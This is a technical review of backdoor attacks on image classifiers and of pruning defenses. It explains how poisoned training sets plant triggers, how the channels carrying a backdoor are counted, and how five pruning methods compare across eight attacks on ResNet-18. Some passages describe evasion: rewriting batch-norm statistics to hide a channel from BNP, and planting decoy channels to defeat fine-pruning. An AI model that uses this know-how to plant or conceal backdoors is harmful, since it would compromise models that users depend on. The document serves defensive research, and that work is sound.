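# How trigger type and network architecture affect the number of channels that carry a backdoor

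## Backdoors, channels and pruning

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. The classifier outputs a label the attacker chose when a picture contains a particular change, called the trigger. It labels ordinary pictures correctly, so testing it on them does not reveal the backdoor. Users are exposed to this risk when they pay a third party to train a model or download finished weights, as many do because training is expensive. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used third-party weights.

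Most research on image backdoors concerns convolutional networks, where a defender can often disable the backdoor by switching off a few internal components called channels. It is unclear how few are enough, as published counts for ResNet-18, a common network, range from two to about 250.

### How a poisoned training set plants a backdoor

The standard example is a stop sign with a small yellow square stuck to it, which a backdoored classifier labels as a speed-limit sign. It comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. Gu et al. pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, scaled to the sign, into some of the training photographs of stop signs and changed the labels of those photographs to "speed limit". They then trained the network on the mixture. Training adjusts the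 weights until the outputs match the labels, and the network can match all of these labels only by classifying a stop sign as a stop sign unless the square is there.

The attack barely changed average accuracy. The network with the yellow-square backdoor classified 89.3% of ordinary signs correctly, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one, although its accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs was lower, at 82.9% against 88.3%. It labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Stickers showing a bomb or a flower worked slightly better, at 94.2% and 93.7%. Gu and colleagues also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

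Later experiments mostly use simpler images and triggers. The images usually come from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. Dunnett and colleagues describe a typical patch trigger as a white square three pixels wide in a fixed corner of the image.

That patch is an example of one of four types of trigger. A patch replaces a small block of pixels with the same pattern in every image. A blended trigger lays a faint second picture, such as a cartoon cat, over the whole image. A warping trigger bends the image slightly without adding a pattern. A sample-specific trigger is a new pattern that the attacker computes from each image. Clean-label attacks differ in their labels. The attacker puts the trigger only on training images that already belong to the target class, so no label is wrong.

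### What the experiments measure

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's target class, excluding images that already belong to that class. Each CIFAR-10 class contains a tenth of the test images, so without this exclusion a network with no backdoor would appear to have an attack success rate of about 10%.

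The poisoning rate is the share of the training images that carry the trigger. Zheng, Tang and colleagues used 10% by default in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022), or 4,500 of their 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Definitions of the rate vary slightly. Gu and colleagues added altered copies to the full training set, so copies of 10% of the images make up 9.1% of the enlarged set. Dunnett and colleagues divide the number of altered images by the number of clean ones, so a share of 10% becomes a ratio of 11.1%. In the digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, a higher rate made the trigger more reliable but also raised the error on ordinary images.

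The attacker also needs a rule for assigning false labels. Under the all-to-one rule, every triggered image gets the same target label. Under the all-to-all rule, a triggered image of class *y* gets the label *y* + 1, and the last class wraps round to the first. (The stop-sign attack was narrower than either because it changed the label of only one class.) The all-to-all rule is more demanding because the network must recognize what the picture shows and then shift the label, instead of mapping the trigger directly to one label, so recognition errors limit the attack. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 100% under all-to-one and 93.89% under all-to-all, where the network's clean accuracy was 94.60%.

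### Channels, and how many ResNet-18 has

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. At each position, a filter produces a number that measures how strongly the input there matches the filter's pattern. These numbers form a new grid, called a feature map. A channel is a feature map together with the filter that produces it, so a layer with 64 filters has 64 channels. Each filter in the next layer takes all 64 feature maps as input. Filters in early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of color, while filters in later layers tend to respond to more complex shapes.

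Many authors call a channel a "filter" or a "neuron", but "neuron" can mislead. Gu and colleagues use it more strictly, to mean a single position in a feature map, and all the neurons in a channel share one filter. The first layer of their network for handwritten digits has 16 channels of 24 × 24 positions, which makes 9,216 neurons in the strict sense. In the pruning literature, where researchers such as Zheng and colleagues use "neuron" for a whole channel, the same layer would have 16 neurons.

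Most of the counts come from ResNet-18, so its size is the natural yardstick. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced the design, in which shortcuts carry the input of each pair of layers past that pair and add it to the output. The first layer has 64 filters. Four stages follow, each with four convolutional layers, and the layers have 64, 128, 256 and 512 filters in the successive stages:

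64 + (4 × 64) + (4 × 128) + (4 × 256) + (4 × 512) = 3,904

Three of the shortcuts have a convolution with 1 × 1 filters, which widens the pair's input to match its output where the number of channels doubles from one stage to the next. These convolutions have 128, 256 and 512 channels, or 896 together, which brings the network's total to 3,904 + 896 = 4,800.

The total depends on that choice of shortcut. He et al. also tried filling the missing channels with zeros, which needs no filters and would reduce the total to 3,904. The version with filters is the common one. For example, *Convolutions and More as Einsum* (2023), which times the individual convolutions of several well-known networks, includes all three shortcut convolutions for ResNet-18. Adapting the network to small images doesn't change the total. The layout in *A Cross-Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2022) uses 3 × 3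 filters in the first layer instead of the original 7 × 7, but it still has 64 of them and keeps the three widening shortcuts.

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) gives ResNet-18 "4810 neurons" and 11 million individual weights. The neuron count is ten higher than 4,800 because it covers every layer that has parameters, including the output layer, which has one output for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Removing an output would remove a class, so 4,800 is the better total to use when calculating a share of channels.

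Pruning means setting the output of chosen channels to zero and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Wu and Wang use a slight variation: they zero a channel's weights but keep its bias, a constant added to the channel's response, because they found that this reduced clean accuracy less. The pruning count is the number of channels a method removes before attack success falls below a stated level. The table gives three such counts as shares of all the channels in ResNet-18 and of two smaller totals.

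| Channels removed | Share of all 4,800 in ResNet-18 | Share of the 512 in its last layer | Share of the 688 in a 20-layer CIFAR-10 ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| 250 | 5.2% | 48.8% | 36.3% |

The third column matters because some defenses prune only the last convolutional layer, where 250 channels are nearly half the total. The fourth matters because "ResNet trained on CIFAR-10" can refer to two kinds of network with very different widths. Kaiming He and colleagues built their own, much thinner ResNets for CIFAR-10, with 16, 32 and 64 filters per layer, and the 20-layer one has only 688 channels.

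Channels also differ in size, which a count of pruned channels doesn't reflect. In the version of ResNet-18 for small images, a filter in the first layer has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights, while a filter in the last convolutional layer has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608.

### From dedicated filters to pruning

The idea that a few channels might carry a backdoor goes back to the 2017 BadNets experiments. Gu and colleagues trained their digit classifier under the all-to-all rule with two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom right corner. They plotted the 16 filters of the first layer, and some appeared to detect only the trigger. They inferred that the deeper layers would represent the trigger in a small number of neurons.

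Gu and colleagues also looked for first-layer filters devoted to the trigger in the traffic-sign network, but found none. They thought this was partly because the signs and their stickers appear at many sizes and angles, so the network might build its trigger detector gradually over several layers. In the last convolutional layer, however, they found three distinct groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present.

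A further experiment tested whether these groups carried the backdoor. Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into them by 20, then retrained the final layers of the network to classify Swedish signs. Accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, from 61.6% without the multiplication, so the groups carried the backdoor rather than merely responding to the sticker. Accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%, which suggests that the backdoor was not completely separate from normal function. The evidence consists of filters picked out by eye and "groups" of neurons, so it does not give a number of channels.

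*Fine-Pruning* (2018) turned the observation into a defense. If the neurons that respond to the trigger are dormant on clean images, a defender who has only clean images can find them by looking for inactivity. The defense removes the least active neurons first. In all three systems tested, attack success stayed high for a while, then dropped sharply once enough neurons had been removed. The drop is delayed because the first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor triggered images, and pruning reaches the neurons that carry the backdoor only after those. The number removed by the time the attack fails is therefore larger than the number that carried the backdoor, possibly much larger.

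The number of channels found to carry a backdoor can depend on how they are counted, even when the network and the backdoor stay the same. In a small digit classifier, for example, Wu and Wang cut attack success to 0.43% by pruning two channels in the second convolutional layer, with clean accuracy at 99.04%. When they instead pruned 150 neurons from the fully connected layer of the same network, attack success was still 4.42%, and clean accuracy was down to 92.48%.

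The effects of the trigger and the architecture are harder to separate. In the BadNets experiments, a mark in a fixed corner got its own first-layer filters and a sticker of varying size and angle did not. The trigger may not be the cause, because the mark was tested on a digit network with two convolutional layers and the sticker on a traffic-sign network with five, and the images differed too. Similarly, when one paper reports two channels and another reports 250, the difference could come from the trigger, the architecture or the counting method. Only comparisons that change one of these and hold the other two fixed can show which is responsible.

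## How the channels carrying a backdoor are counted

Researchers use "the number of backdoor channels" for three quantities. Some count the channels that each weaken the backdoor when removed alone, and some count the channels whose activation changes strongly when the trigger appears. Others count the channels they pruned to remove the backdoor. These counts can differ widely for the same network, because a channel can respond to the trigger without affecting the output, and several channels can have the same effect, so that removing only one of them barely weakens the backdoor.

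### Removing one channel at a time

Zheng and colleagues gave an exact definition of the single-removal test in 2022. It starts from the backdoor loss, which is the network's average cross-entropy on triggered images, measured against their true labels. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to a label, so it is large when that probability is small. A working backdoor makes this loss high, since the network gives the true labels almost no probability. The backdoor sensitivity α of a channel is the loss before its removal minus the loss after:

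α = L(whole network) − L(network without the channel)

A positive α means that removing the channel lowered the loss. Predictions on the triggered images moved back toward their true labels, so the channel had been supporting the backdoor. The sign is easy to misread because removing a useful component normally raises the loss. Zheng and colleagues call a channel a backdoor neuron if its sensitivity exceeds a threshold τ. Their definition allows any positive τ, so the number of backdoor neurons depends on the τ chosen.

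Li, Yu and Yi (2024), in *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, ran the same test but computed the loss with the attacker's label instead of the true one. A working backdoor makes that loss low, so they reversed the subtraction, and a positive value still means that the channel supports the backdoor.

The two versions can give different results. Suppose a network gives a triggered picture of a dog a 98% probability of being an airplane, the target class, and a 1% probability of being a dog. If removing a channel changes these to 10% and 80%, both measures are positive, at 4.38 for the true-label version and 2.28 for the attacker's-label version. If the removal instead makes the network classify the picture as a cat, with airplane at 10% and dog still at 1%, the attacker's-label version is still 2.28, but the true-label version is zero. The attack has failed in both cases, so the attacker's-label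 version is closer to the attack success rate, while the true-label version also depends on the network recovering the correct answer.

Adding up the scores from removing channels one at a time does not predict the effect of removing several at once. Li and colleagues don't prune directly by such scores because removing several filters has a nonlinear effect on the loss. Both versions also require triggered images, which a defender normally lacks, so Li and colleagues' own defense must first reconstruct an approximate trigger.

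### Comparing activations with and without the trigger

The activation test removes nothing. It runs each image through the network twice, with and without the trigger, and records how much each channel's output changes. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, named the result trigger-activated change, or TAC. For channel *k* of layer *l*, averaged over *N* test images *x*, it is

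TAC(l, k) = (1/N) Σ ‖F(x) − F(δ(x))‖₂

where F is the channel's feature map, δ(x) is the image with the trigger, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared differences over all positions in the map.

This formula ignores the direction of the change. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, use a signed version, which averages the triggered activation minus the clean one. If the trigger raises a channel by 3 on half the images and lowers it by 3 on the other half, the unsigned TAC is 3 and the signed TAC is zero. The choice matters because a backdoor could work by suppressing channels that clean images activate, rather than by switching channels on, as *Fine-Pruning* pointed out in 2018. Ranking channels from highest to lowest signed TAC would put the suppressed channels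 last.

Differences in feature-map size also complicate counts of high-TAC channels across a whole network. In the version of ResNet-18 for small images, a feature map has 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions in the first stage and 4 × 4 = 16 in the last. If every position changes by the same amount, the unsigned TAC is eight times larger in the first stage (√1,024 = 32, against √16 = 4). A single cut-off for all layers would therefore favor channels in early layers.

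Shortcuts also repeat the signal, so a count over all layers includes it more than once. For example, a change the trigger causes in channel 37 of one pair of layers also reaches channel 37 of the next pair. Li and colleagues found that the trigger activated channels with almost the same index numbers in the last two pairs of layers of an infected ResNet-18. Their defense can prune channels that share an index as a group.

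A large TAC also doesn't show that a channel matters to the attack, since the change may have no effect on later layers. The connection between a channel's TAC and the attack is simple only at the end of the network. ResNet-18 feeds 512 numbers, one for each channel of the last stage, into its output layer, which multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. There, a channel's contribution to the target class's score is its signed TAC multiplied by its weight for that class. Iwahana and colleagues concentrate on this layer because the trigger's effects in all earlier layers accumulate in it.

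### Pruning until the attack fails

To obtain a pruning count, a researcher ranks the channels by some rule, removes them in that order and stops when the attack success rate falls below a chosen level, such as 10%. Measuring that rate requires the trigger, so a defender who doesn't have it must use some other rule to decide when to stop.

The count is the smallest number of channels that must be removed to make the attack fail. Suppose three channels respond to the trigger and add 6, 5 and 1 to the target class's score, for a total of 12, and the attack succeeds if the total is higher than the true class's score. If the true class scores 8, removing the channel that adds 6 leaves a total of 6, so the attack fails and the count is one. If the true class scores 4, the remaining 6 is still higher, so the channel that adds 5 must also be removed. The count is then two, although the same three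 channels respond to the trigger in both cases.

The table shows the other measures applied to the same example, assuming that there are only two classes, the network turns scores into probabilities with softmax, and a single removal counts if it changes the loss by more than 0.5.

| Quantity | True class scores 8 | True class scores 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Channels that add to the target score | 3 | 3 |
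| Single removals that count, true label in the loss | 3 | 3 |
| Single removals that count, attacker's label in the loss | 2 | 0 |
| Fewest removals that break the attack | 1 | 2 |
| Pruning count if the method removes the weakest channel first | 2 | 3 |

The zero arises because the channels are redundant. When the true class scores 4, removing any single channel hardly changes the probability the network assigns to the attacker's label, so the attacker's-label loss barely moves. The true-label loss changes more, falling by 5.87 when the strongest channel is removed, even though the attack still succeeds. A fourth channel that reacted to the trigger but whose output the later layers did not use would raise a count based on TAC and leave every row of the table unchanged.

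The last row shows the effect of a poor ranking. A method that removes the channel adding 1 before the other two needs one extra removal in each case. If it first removed 100 channels unrelated to the trigger, it would need 101 extra removals. A pruning count is therefore an upper bound on the smallest set of channels whose removal breaks the attack. If a method succeeds after removing 250 channels, removing only three might also have been enough.

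Checking every smaller set is impractical. The 4,800 channels of ResNet-18 form about 11.5 million pairs and 18 billion triples. Low counts are therefore much more informative than high ones. If the count is two, a researcher only has to test whether a single channel is enough, which takes 4,800 trials.

The bound depends on the stated level of attack success. It also needs a condition on clean accuracy, because removing channels that every image relies on can stop a network from giving the attacker's label just by breaking the network. The researcher should keep pruning after attack success first falls below the stated level, since it doesn't always keep falling. In 2021, Wu and Wang cut the optimization in ANP to 20 steps and pruned a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor. Attack success dropped at first, then rose again once they had removed more than 10% of the channels.

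### How five defenses rank the channels

Five pruning methods recur in the literature, each with its own criterion for flagging a channel as suspicious. In the table, *u* is a number the user chooses.

| Method | Channels it removes first | Data it needs | Default stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning (FP) | Least active on clean images, last convolutional layer only | Clean images | Clean accuracy falls by a set amount |
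| Entropy-based pruning (EP) | Lowest entropy of responses | Poisoned training set | Below layer mean − *u* standard deviations |
| Batch-normalization-statistics pruning (BNP) | Largest mismatch between stored and clean statistics | Clean images | Above layer mean + *u* standard deviations |
| Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) | Smallest values in a learned mask | Clean images | Mask value below 0.2 |
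| Channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP) | Largest possible response to a change in the input | None | Above layer mean + *u* standard deviations |

**FP** prunes channels in order of their average activation on clean images, lowest first, so it removes idle channels before those that activate only on the trigger. It stops when accuracy on held-out clean images drops too far, then retrains the network briefly. In the 2018 tests on face, speech and traffic-sign recognition, attack success fell sharply only after FP had removed 68% to 82% of the channels in the last convolutional layer. In ResNet-18, whose last layer has 512 channels, that would be about 350 to 420 channels.

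For each image in the poisoned training set, **EP** takes the highest value in a channel's feature map before the activation function cuts off negative values. In an ordinary channel, these values form roughly a bell curve. In a channel that detects the trigger, the poisoned images form a second, smaller, separate hump. EP rescales each channel's values to the same variance and computes their differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A bell curve has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so a second hump lowers the entropy.

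A bell curve with a variance of 1 has an entropy of 1.42. If 10% of the images carry the trigger and it shifts a channel's response by ten times the normal spread, the entropy after rescaling falls to about 0.59. EP has no labels showing which images carry the trigger, but its data includes their effect, so of the five methods it comes closest to having access to the trigger.

**BNP** looks for the same hump without the poisoned images. Many convolutional networks, including ResNet-18, contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale each channel using a mean and a variance stored during training. If the training set was poisoned, the stored values describe a mixture of clean and triggered images. The defender measures the mean and variance again on clean images and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two bell curves that these values define. The divergence is zero if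 they match. With μ and σ for the clean images and μ′ and σ′ for the stored values, the formula is

D = log(σ′/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ′)²) / 2σ′² − ½

For the channel in the worked case, D would be about 0.75 if the stored statistics reflected the full shift. They may reflect less of it, because they cover every position in the feature map, while EP uses only the highest value. Zheng and colleagues found that ten clean images were enough for BNP to work against a patch, a blended and a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10.

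The poisoning rate affects both rankings. At a rate of 1% instead of 10%, the same channel with the same shift would have an entropy of 1.13 and a divergence of 0.10. It would stand out much less, so a method might remove more channels unrelated to the backdoor before reaching this one. The pruning count would then rise even though the backdoor still worked through the same channel.

**ANP** learns its ranking. It gives every channel a mask value between 0 and 1, which multiplies the channel's weights, and adjusts all the values together on a small set of clean images. Wu and Wang used 500. The method looks for masks that keep the following sum small:

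0.2 × (loss of the masked network) + 0.8 × (worst loss after small changes to weights and biases)

The worst case allows each channel's weights and bias to change by up to 40%. ANP is based on the idea that a backdoor channel is inactive on clean images, but a small increase in its weights or bias can activate it and push clean images toward the target class. Reducing the channel's mask value prevents this. After 2,000 steps, ANP prunes every channel with a mask value below 0.2.

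Networks without a backdoor also have sensitive channels, so ANP can remove channels unrelated to the trigger. Wu and Wang suspect that this is why the full 2,000 steps required pruning about one percentage point more of the network than shorter runs did, or roughly 48 extra channels in ResNet-18. ANP's settings affect the count even more. Against a blended trigger, ANP removed 159 channels when each perturbation was limited to 10% and computed in one step, and attack success was still 65.19%. With a 40% limit and one step, it removed 233 channels and attack success fell to 0.46%. With the same limit and ten steps, it removed 296, but attack success was 31.34%. The attack was the same in all three cases, so the number of channels that ANP removes at its default mask threshold does not measure the backdoor's size.

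**CLP** uses only the network's weights. A trigger is a small change to an image that causes a large change in the output, so Zheng and colleagues reasoned in the Lipschitzness paper that the channels detecting it must be unusually sensitive to their input. A channel's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in the image that causes it. The exact value is hard to compute, but multiplying a measure of the size of the channel's own weights by similar measures for all the earlier layers gives an upper bound. The earlier layers contribute the same factor to every channel in a layer, so CLP drops it and compares the channels' own weights, including batch normalization's scaling. The bound covers every possible change to the image, so a high value doesn't show that a channel responds to the trigger in particular. In a ResNet-18 with a patch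 backdoor, however, most channels with extreme TAC also had abnormally high bounds.

EP, BNP and CLP set the threshold the same way. Each calculates the mean and standard deviation of its scores within a layer and removes channels whose scores lie more than *u* standard deviations to one side of the mean, with *u* = 3 as the default on CIFAR-10. If the scores were normally distributed, about 0.13% would lie that far out by chance, or about six of the 4,800 channels in a ResNet-18 with no backdoor. In any set of numbers, fewer than a tenth can lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, and the same holds below it, so at the default setting these methods can remove at most 51 channels from a layer of 512. If 100 channels in that layer shared the backdoor equally, their scores would shift the mean and widen the standard deviation so much that none of them would count as outliers.

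The threshold therefore relies on backdoor channels being rare, an assumption Zheng and colleagues state for EP. Lowering *u* step by step until the attack fails removes this limit on the count and gives a pruning count. The number of channels removed at the default setting mostly reflects how many scores are outliers.

### Whether the backdoor has channels of its own

All five methods assume that the channels carrying the backdoor differ measurably from those used for normal classification. Dunnett and colleagues trace this idea to the 2017 BadNets paper and question it in their 2024 survey. They point to the TAC plots published with CLP, in which most channels respond to the trigger at least slightly and do not form two distinct clusters. They conclude that pruning may not be the best strategy. They also object that the BNP paper illustrates the mismatch in stored statistics with a single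 backdoor filter and doesn't give the distribution of scores across all layers.

The objection is sound for TAC counts. Without a gap between two clusters, any cut-off is arbitrary, and so is the number of channels above it. The objection is weaker as an argument against pruning. A patch or a blended picture changes the pixels, so most channels would respond somewhat even if the network had no backdoor, and a small TAC therefore doesn't show that a channel helps the attack. The plots, which cover one patch attack on ResNet-18, also show a few channels in some layers with TAC far above the rest, so the channels can form a continuous range and still include a few that matter much more than the others.

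A more serious problem is that some channels support both the clean task and the backdoor. Li and colleagues found such channels in an infected ResNet-18 by measuring how each removal affected results on clean and triggered images. Removing them weakens the backdoor but also lowers clean accuracy. A single channel can serve both tasks because its output has no upper limit, so moderate values can represent something in an ordinary picture while very high values signal the trigger. Some defenses therefore cap a channel's output instead of setting it to zero.

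An attacker can also create the overlap on purpose. The 2018 fine-pruning paper describes an attacker who prunes the idle channels from a clean network, trains the backdoor into the remaining channels, and then puts the idle ones back as decoys. In the face-recognition network, the decoys made up about 84% of the last convolutional layer, and clean and triggered images activated the same remaining channels. Pruning by activity stopped the attack only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

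Overlap might also arise without such effort. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested a clean-label attack on spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. It pruned the least active units in one late layer until clean accuracy fell by four percentage points, but attack success barely changed in most cases. The paper attributes this to the network learning the trigger with units that clean images already used. The experiment did not isolate that cause, and a poor ranking of the units could produce the same result.

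The methods may rank channels poorly, because they often miss the ones that respond most. Iwahana and colleagues report that the scores of existing defenses, including FP, ANP and CLP, often agree poorly with TAC. Their own method estimates TAC in the layer before the output using only clean images. Even with that better guide, they removed backdoors more effectively by retraining the network than by pruning it, which fits the view that part of the backdoor lies in channels the network also needs.

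Other evidence supports a difference of degree. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that backdoor channels deviate from the usual relationship between the size of a channel's weights and its importance to the model's performance, because they contain extra weight that serves the trigger. Zheng and colleagues report that their two scores correlate highly with the channels most responsible for the backdoor.

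The idea of a distinct set of backdoor channels holds only as a claim about removal. For many attacks, removing a small group of channels disables the backdoor and leaves clean accuracy almost intact. On ResNet-18, the group can be as small as two. Other channels may still respond to the trigger, and more than one such group may exist. In the toy example with a true-class score of 8, removing either the channel that adds 6 or the channel that adds 5 breaks the attack, so two methods could each report a count of one, name different channels, and both be right. To test whether a method identifies the channels that actually carry a backdoor, researchers have to plant one in channels they chose.

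## Eight attacks counted on the same architecture

The most direct comparison of triggers is a table in the supplement to the 2022 paper by Zheng and colleagues. It covers eight attacks on ResNet-18, each with a 10% poisoning rate. For each attack, they ran EP, BNP and ANP. They gradually loosened each method's cut-off until the attack success rate fell below 10%, then counted the channels it had removed.

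Two of the attacks use a patch of 3 × 3 random pixels, one with all-to-one labels and the other with all-to-all labels. The reflection attack resembles the blended attack, but the picture it adds looks like a natural reflection. The label-consistent attack is a clean-label attack with a patch. WaNet uses a warping trigger. The input-aware attack and SSBA (sample-specific backdoor attack) use sample-specific triggers.

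Each cell under a method gives the number of channels removed, followed in brackets by the clean accuracy and attack success rate after pruning, both in percent.

| Attack | Accuracy before pruning | EP | BNP | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, all-to-one | 93.86 | 2 (93.86, 5.22) | 3 (93.84, 1.84) | 4 (93.60, 5.23) |
| Patch, all-to-all | 94.60 | 7 (94.73, 2.00) | 10 (94.64, 7.70) | 235 (80.00, 3.44) |
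| Blended | 94.17 | 2 (94.21, 3.40) | 2 (94.21, 3.40) | 27 (93.84, 5.21) |
| Label-consistent | 94.99 | 19 (94.86, 7.11) | 71 (94.07, 9.67) | 256 (91.45, 7.20) |
| Reflection | 94.24 | 79 (93.18, 8.94) | 6 (93.97, 7.12) | 186 (63.91, 1.29) |
| Input-aware | 93.87 | 10 (93.67, 8.07) | 6 (93.68, 7.63) | 36 (93.27, 4.83) |
| WaNet | 94.11 | 43 (93.43, 4.06) | 13 (94.87, 9.64) | 3 (94.99, 1.31) |
| SSBA (Tiny-ImageNet) | 66.51 | 5 (66.41, 4.13) | 5 (66.36, 6.04) | 7 (66.49, 2.81) |

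Counts range from two to about 250 within a single table, even though the architecture, the poisoning rate and the target level of attack success are the same throughout.

A pruning count is an upper bound, so the lowest of the three counts is the best estimate for each attack. The lowest counts range from 2 to 19 of the 4,800 channels (0.04% to 0.4%), and only the label-consistent attack needs more than seven. The lowest count therefore varies by a factor of at most 9.5 between attacks. Counts for the same attack can vary more between methods, from 7 to 235 (a factor of 34) for the all-to-all patch and from 6 to 186 (a factor of 31) for the reflection attack.

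### How the ranking changes with the method

EP counts the most channels for the reflection attack, at 79, followed by WaNet at 43. BNP counts only six for the reflection attack and 71 for the label-consistent attack, far more than for any other attack. ANP also needs the most channels for the label-consistent attack, but it needs the fewest for WaNet, which ranks second under both EP and BNP.

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, with 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. Calculated from the table, it is 0.75 between EP and BNP, 0.42 between BNP and ANP, and 0.29 between EP and ANP. Most of ANP's disagreement comes from WaNet, and without that row its correlation rises to 0.88 with BNP and 0.76 with EP. These figures are rough because they cover only seven or eight attacks, but they suggest that the methods partly agree on which attacks need more channels.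 Under all three methods, the all-to-one patch and SSBA have low counts and the label-consistent attack has a fairly high one.

Against the blended attack, EP and BNP probably removed the same channels, because each removed two and left the same clean accuracy and attack success to two decimal places.

Large differences can arise because EP and BNP apply one setting to all 20 convolutional layers. If an attack depends on a channel whose score lies 2.5 standard deviations from its layer's mean, the method must also remove every channel in the network whose score is at least as extreme. Even if the scores followed a bell curve, about 30 of the 4,800 channels would lie that far out by chance. EP's count of 79 for the reflection attack may have arisen this way, since BNP stopped the attack by removing six channels.

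BNP's count can also change when the network's behavior doesn't. Batch normalization turns a channel's response *x* into γ(*x* − μ)/σ + β, where μ and σ are the stored mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. Zheng and colleagues point out that an attacker can rewrite these four numbers without changing the result. Suppose a channel has μ = 1, σ = 3, γ = 3 and β = 0, so its output is *x* − 1. If its true mean and standard deviation on clean images are 0 and 1, BNP measures a divergence of 0.71. The attacker can change the stored values to μ = 0 and σ = 1, and set γ = 1 and β = −1. The output is still *x* − 1 for every image, so the backdoor works as before, but the divergence is now zero, which gives BNP no basis for removing the channel.

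The single-removal test doesn't depend on these rankings. Zheng and colleagues plotted its results for the channels of one layer in each of four networks. The sensitivity scale extends to about 15 for the patch, 10 for WaNet and 6 for the blended attack, but only to 1.5 for the reflection attack. This suggests that one channel can have a very large effect on a patch backdoor, while the channels behind the reflection attack may be redundant. The evidence is weak because the plots show different layers for different attacks, and the reflection backdoor may depend more on a layer that wasn't plotted.

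### High counts from failed searches

Two of ANP's highest counts come from badly damaged networks. By the time ANP had stopped the attacks, clean accuracy had fallen from 94.60% to 80.00% for the all-to-all patch attack and from 94.24% to 63.91% for the reflection attack. ANP had removed many channels that the network needed for ordinary pictures, and some of the fall in attack success may reflect that damage. This is especially likely under all-to-all labels, where the attack also fails when the network misrecognizes the picture.

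Both attacks could be stopped without such damage. EP stopped the all-to-all attack by removing seven channels, with accuracy at 94.73%, and BNP stopped the reflection attack by removing six, with accuracy at 93.97%. ANP removed 235 and 186 channels because it ranked them poorly, so these counts are not evidence that the backdoors occupy hundreds of channels.

Zheng and colleagues reported that attack success at ANP's default mask cut-off was still 86.22% for the all-to-all patch and 26.96% for the reflection attack. Tuning ANP can give better results. In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) chose ANP's best result against an all-to-all patch on the same architecture and dataset. Attack success fell from 92.18% to 6.16%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.65% to 88.58%. This loss of clean accuracy is still noticeable, but much smaller than the drop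 to 80.00%.

ANP's count of 256 for the label-consistent attack is less clearly a failure, since accuracy fell by only 3.5 points. But EP's count was far lower, at 19, and accuracy fell by 0.13 points.

The step size also affects the counts. Channels were removed until the attack success rate fell below 10%, and the final rates range from 1.29% to 9.67%. Where the final rate is far below 10%, the last step may have removed more channels than necessary. For example, the success rates of ANP and the reflection attack could have fallen below 10% well before the 186th channel was removed.

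### Differences other than the trigger

Zheng and colleagues ran SSBA only on Tiny-ImageNet, because CIFAR-10 images are too small for it. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and 64 × 64 pixel images, and the network classified only 66.51% of its ordinary test images correctly. The other seven attacks were counted only on CIFAR-10. The SSBA counts of 5, 5 and 7 could therefore reflect the dataset as much as the trigger.

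In the same paper, whether WaNet or the reflection attack had the higher success rate after ANP depended on the dataset. At ANP's default settings on CIFAR-10, WaNet's success rate fell to 0.51% and the reflection attack's to 26.96%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the corresponding rates were 86.98% for WaNet and 0.21% for the reflection attack. These are success rates, not counts, but they make it doubtful that WaNet would still have the lowest count under ANP on a different dataset.

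The methods also worked from different information. EP has or ties for the lowest count on five of the eight attacks, and its access to the poisoned training set may explain part of that lead.

Each cell reports one result, with no spread over repeated training runs. The paper's checklist is marked "yes" for reporting error bars, but the tables contain none. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a difference such as 2 versus 6 would remain after retraining.

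The WaNet row suggests that the counts may even come from different runs. The unpruned network had an accuracy of 94.11%, but the table lists 94.99% after ANP removed three channels and 94.87% after BNP removed 13. The rise to 94.99% means 88 more correct answers on a test set of 10,000 pictures. Removing backdoor channels can raise accuracy slightly, but this rise is much larger than any other in the table. At its default settings, ANP left accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.12%. A simple explanation is that the WaNet counts came from a different network than the one with 94.11% accuracy. EP's count of 43, with an accuracy of 93.43%, could come from yet another.

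The number of channels that carry a backdoor may vary between training runs. Koldenhof (2023), in *Neural Network Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Triggers and Pruning Channels*, a master's thesis at the University of Twente, tested defenses on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, with a patch trigger and a blended trigger. The performance of Koldenhof's own method, which reconstructs the trigger and then prunes channels, varied significantly between networks with the same architecture, dataset and backdoor but different initial weights. So did that of the other defenses in the thesis, including CLP. The finding concerns how well the defenses worked, not how many channels they removed, but a channel ranking that succeeds on one network and fails on another would give very different counts for the two.

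### Lower poisoning rates
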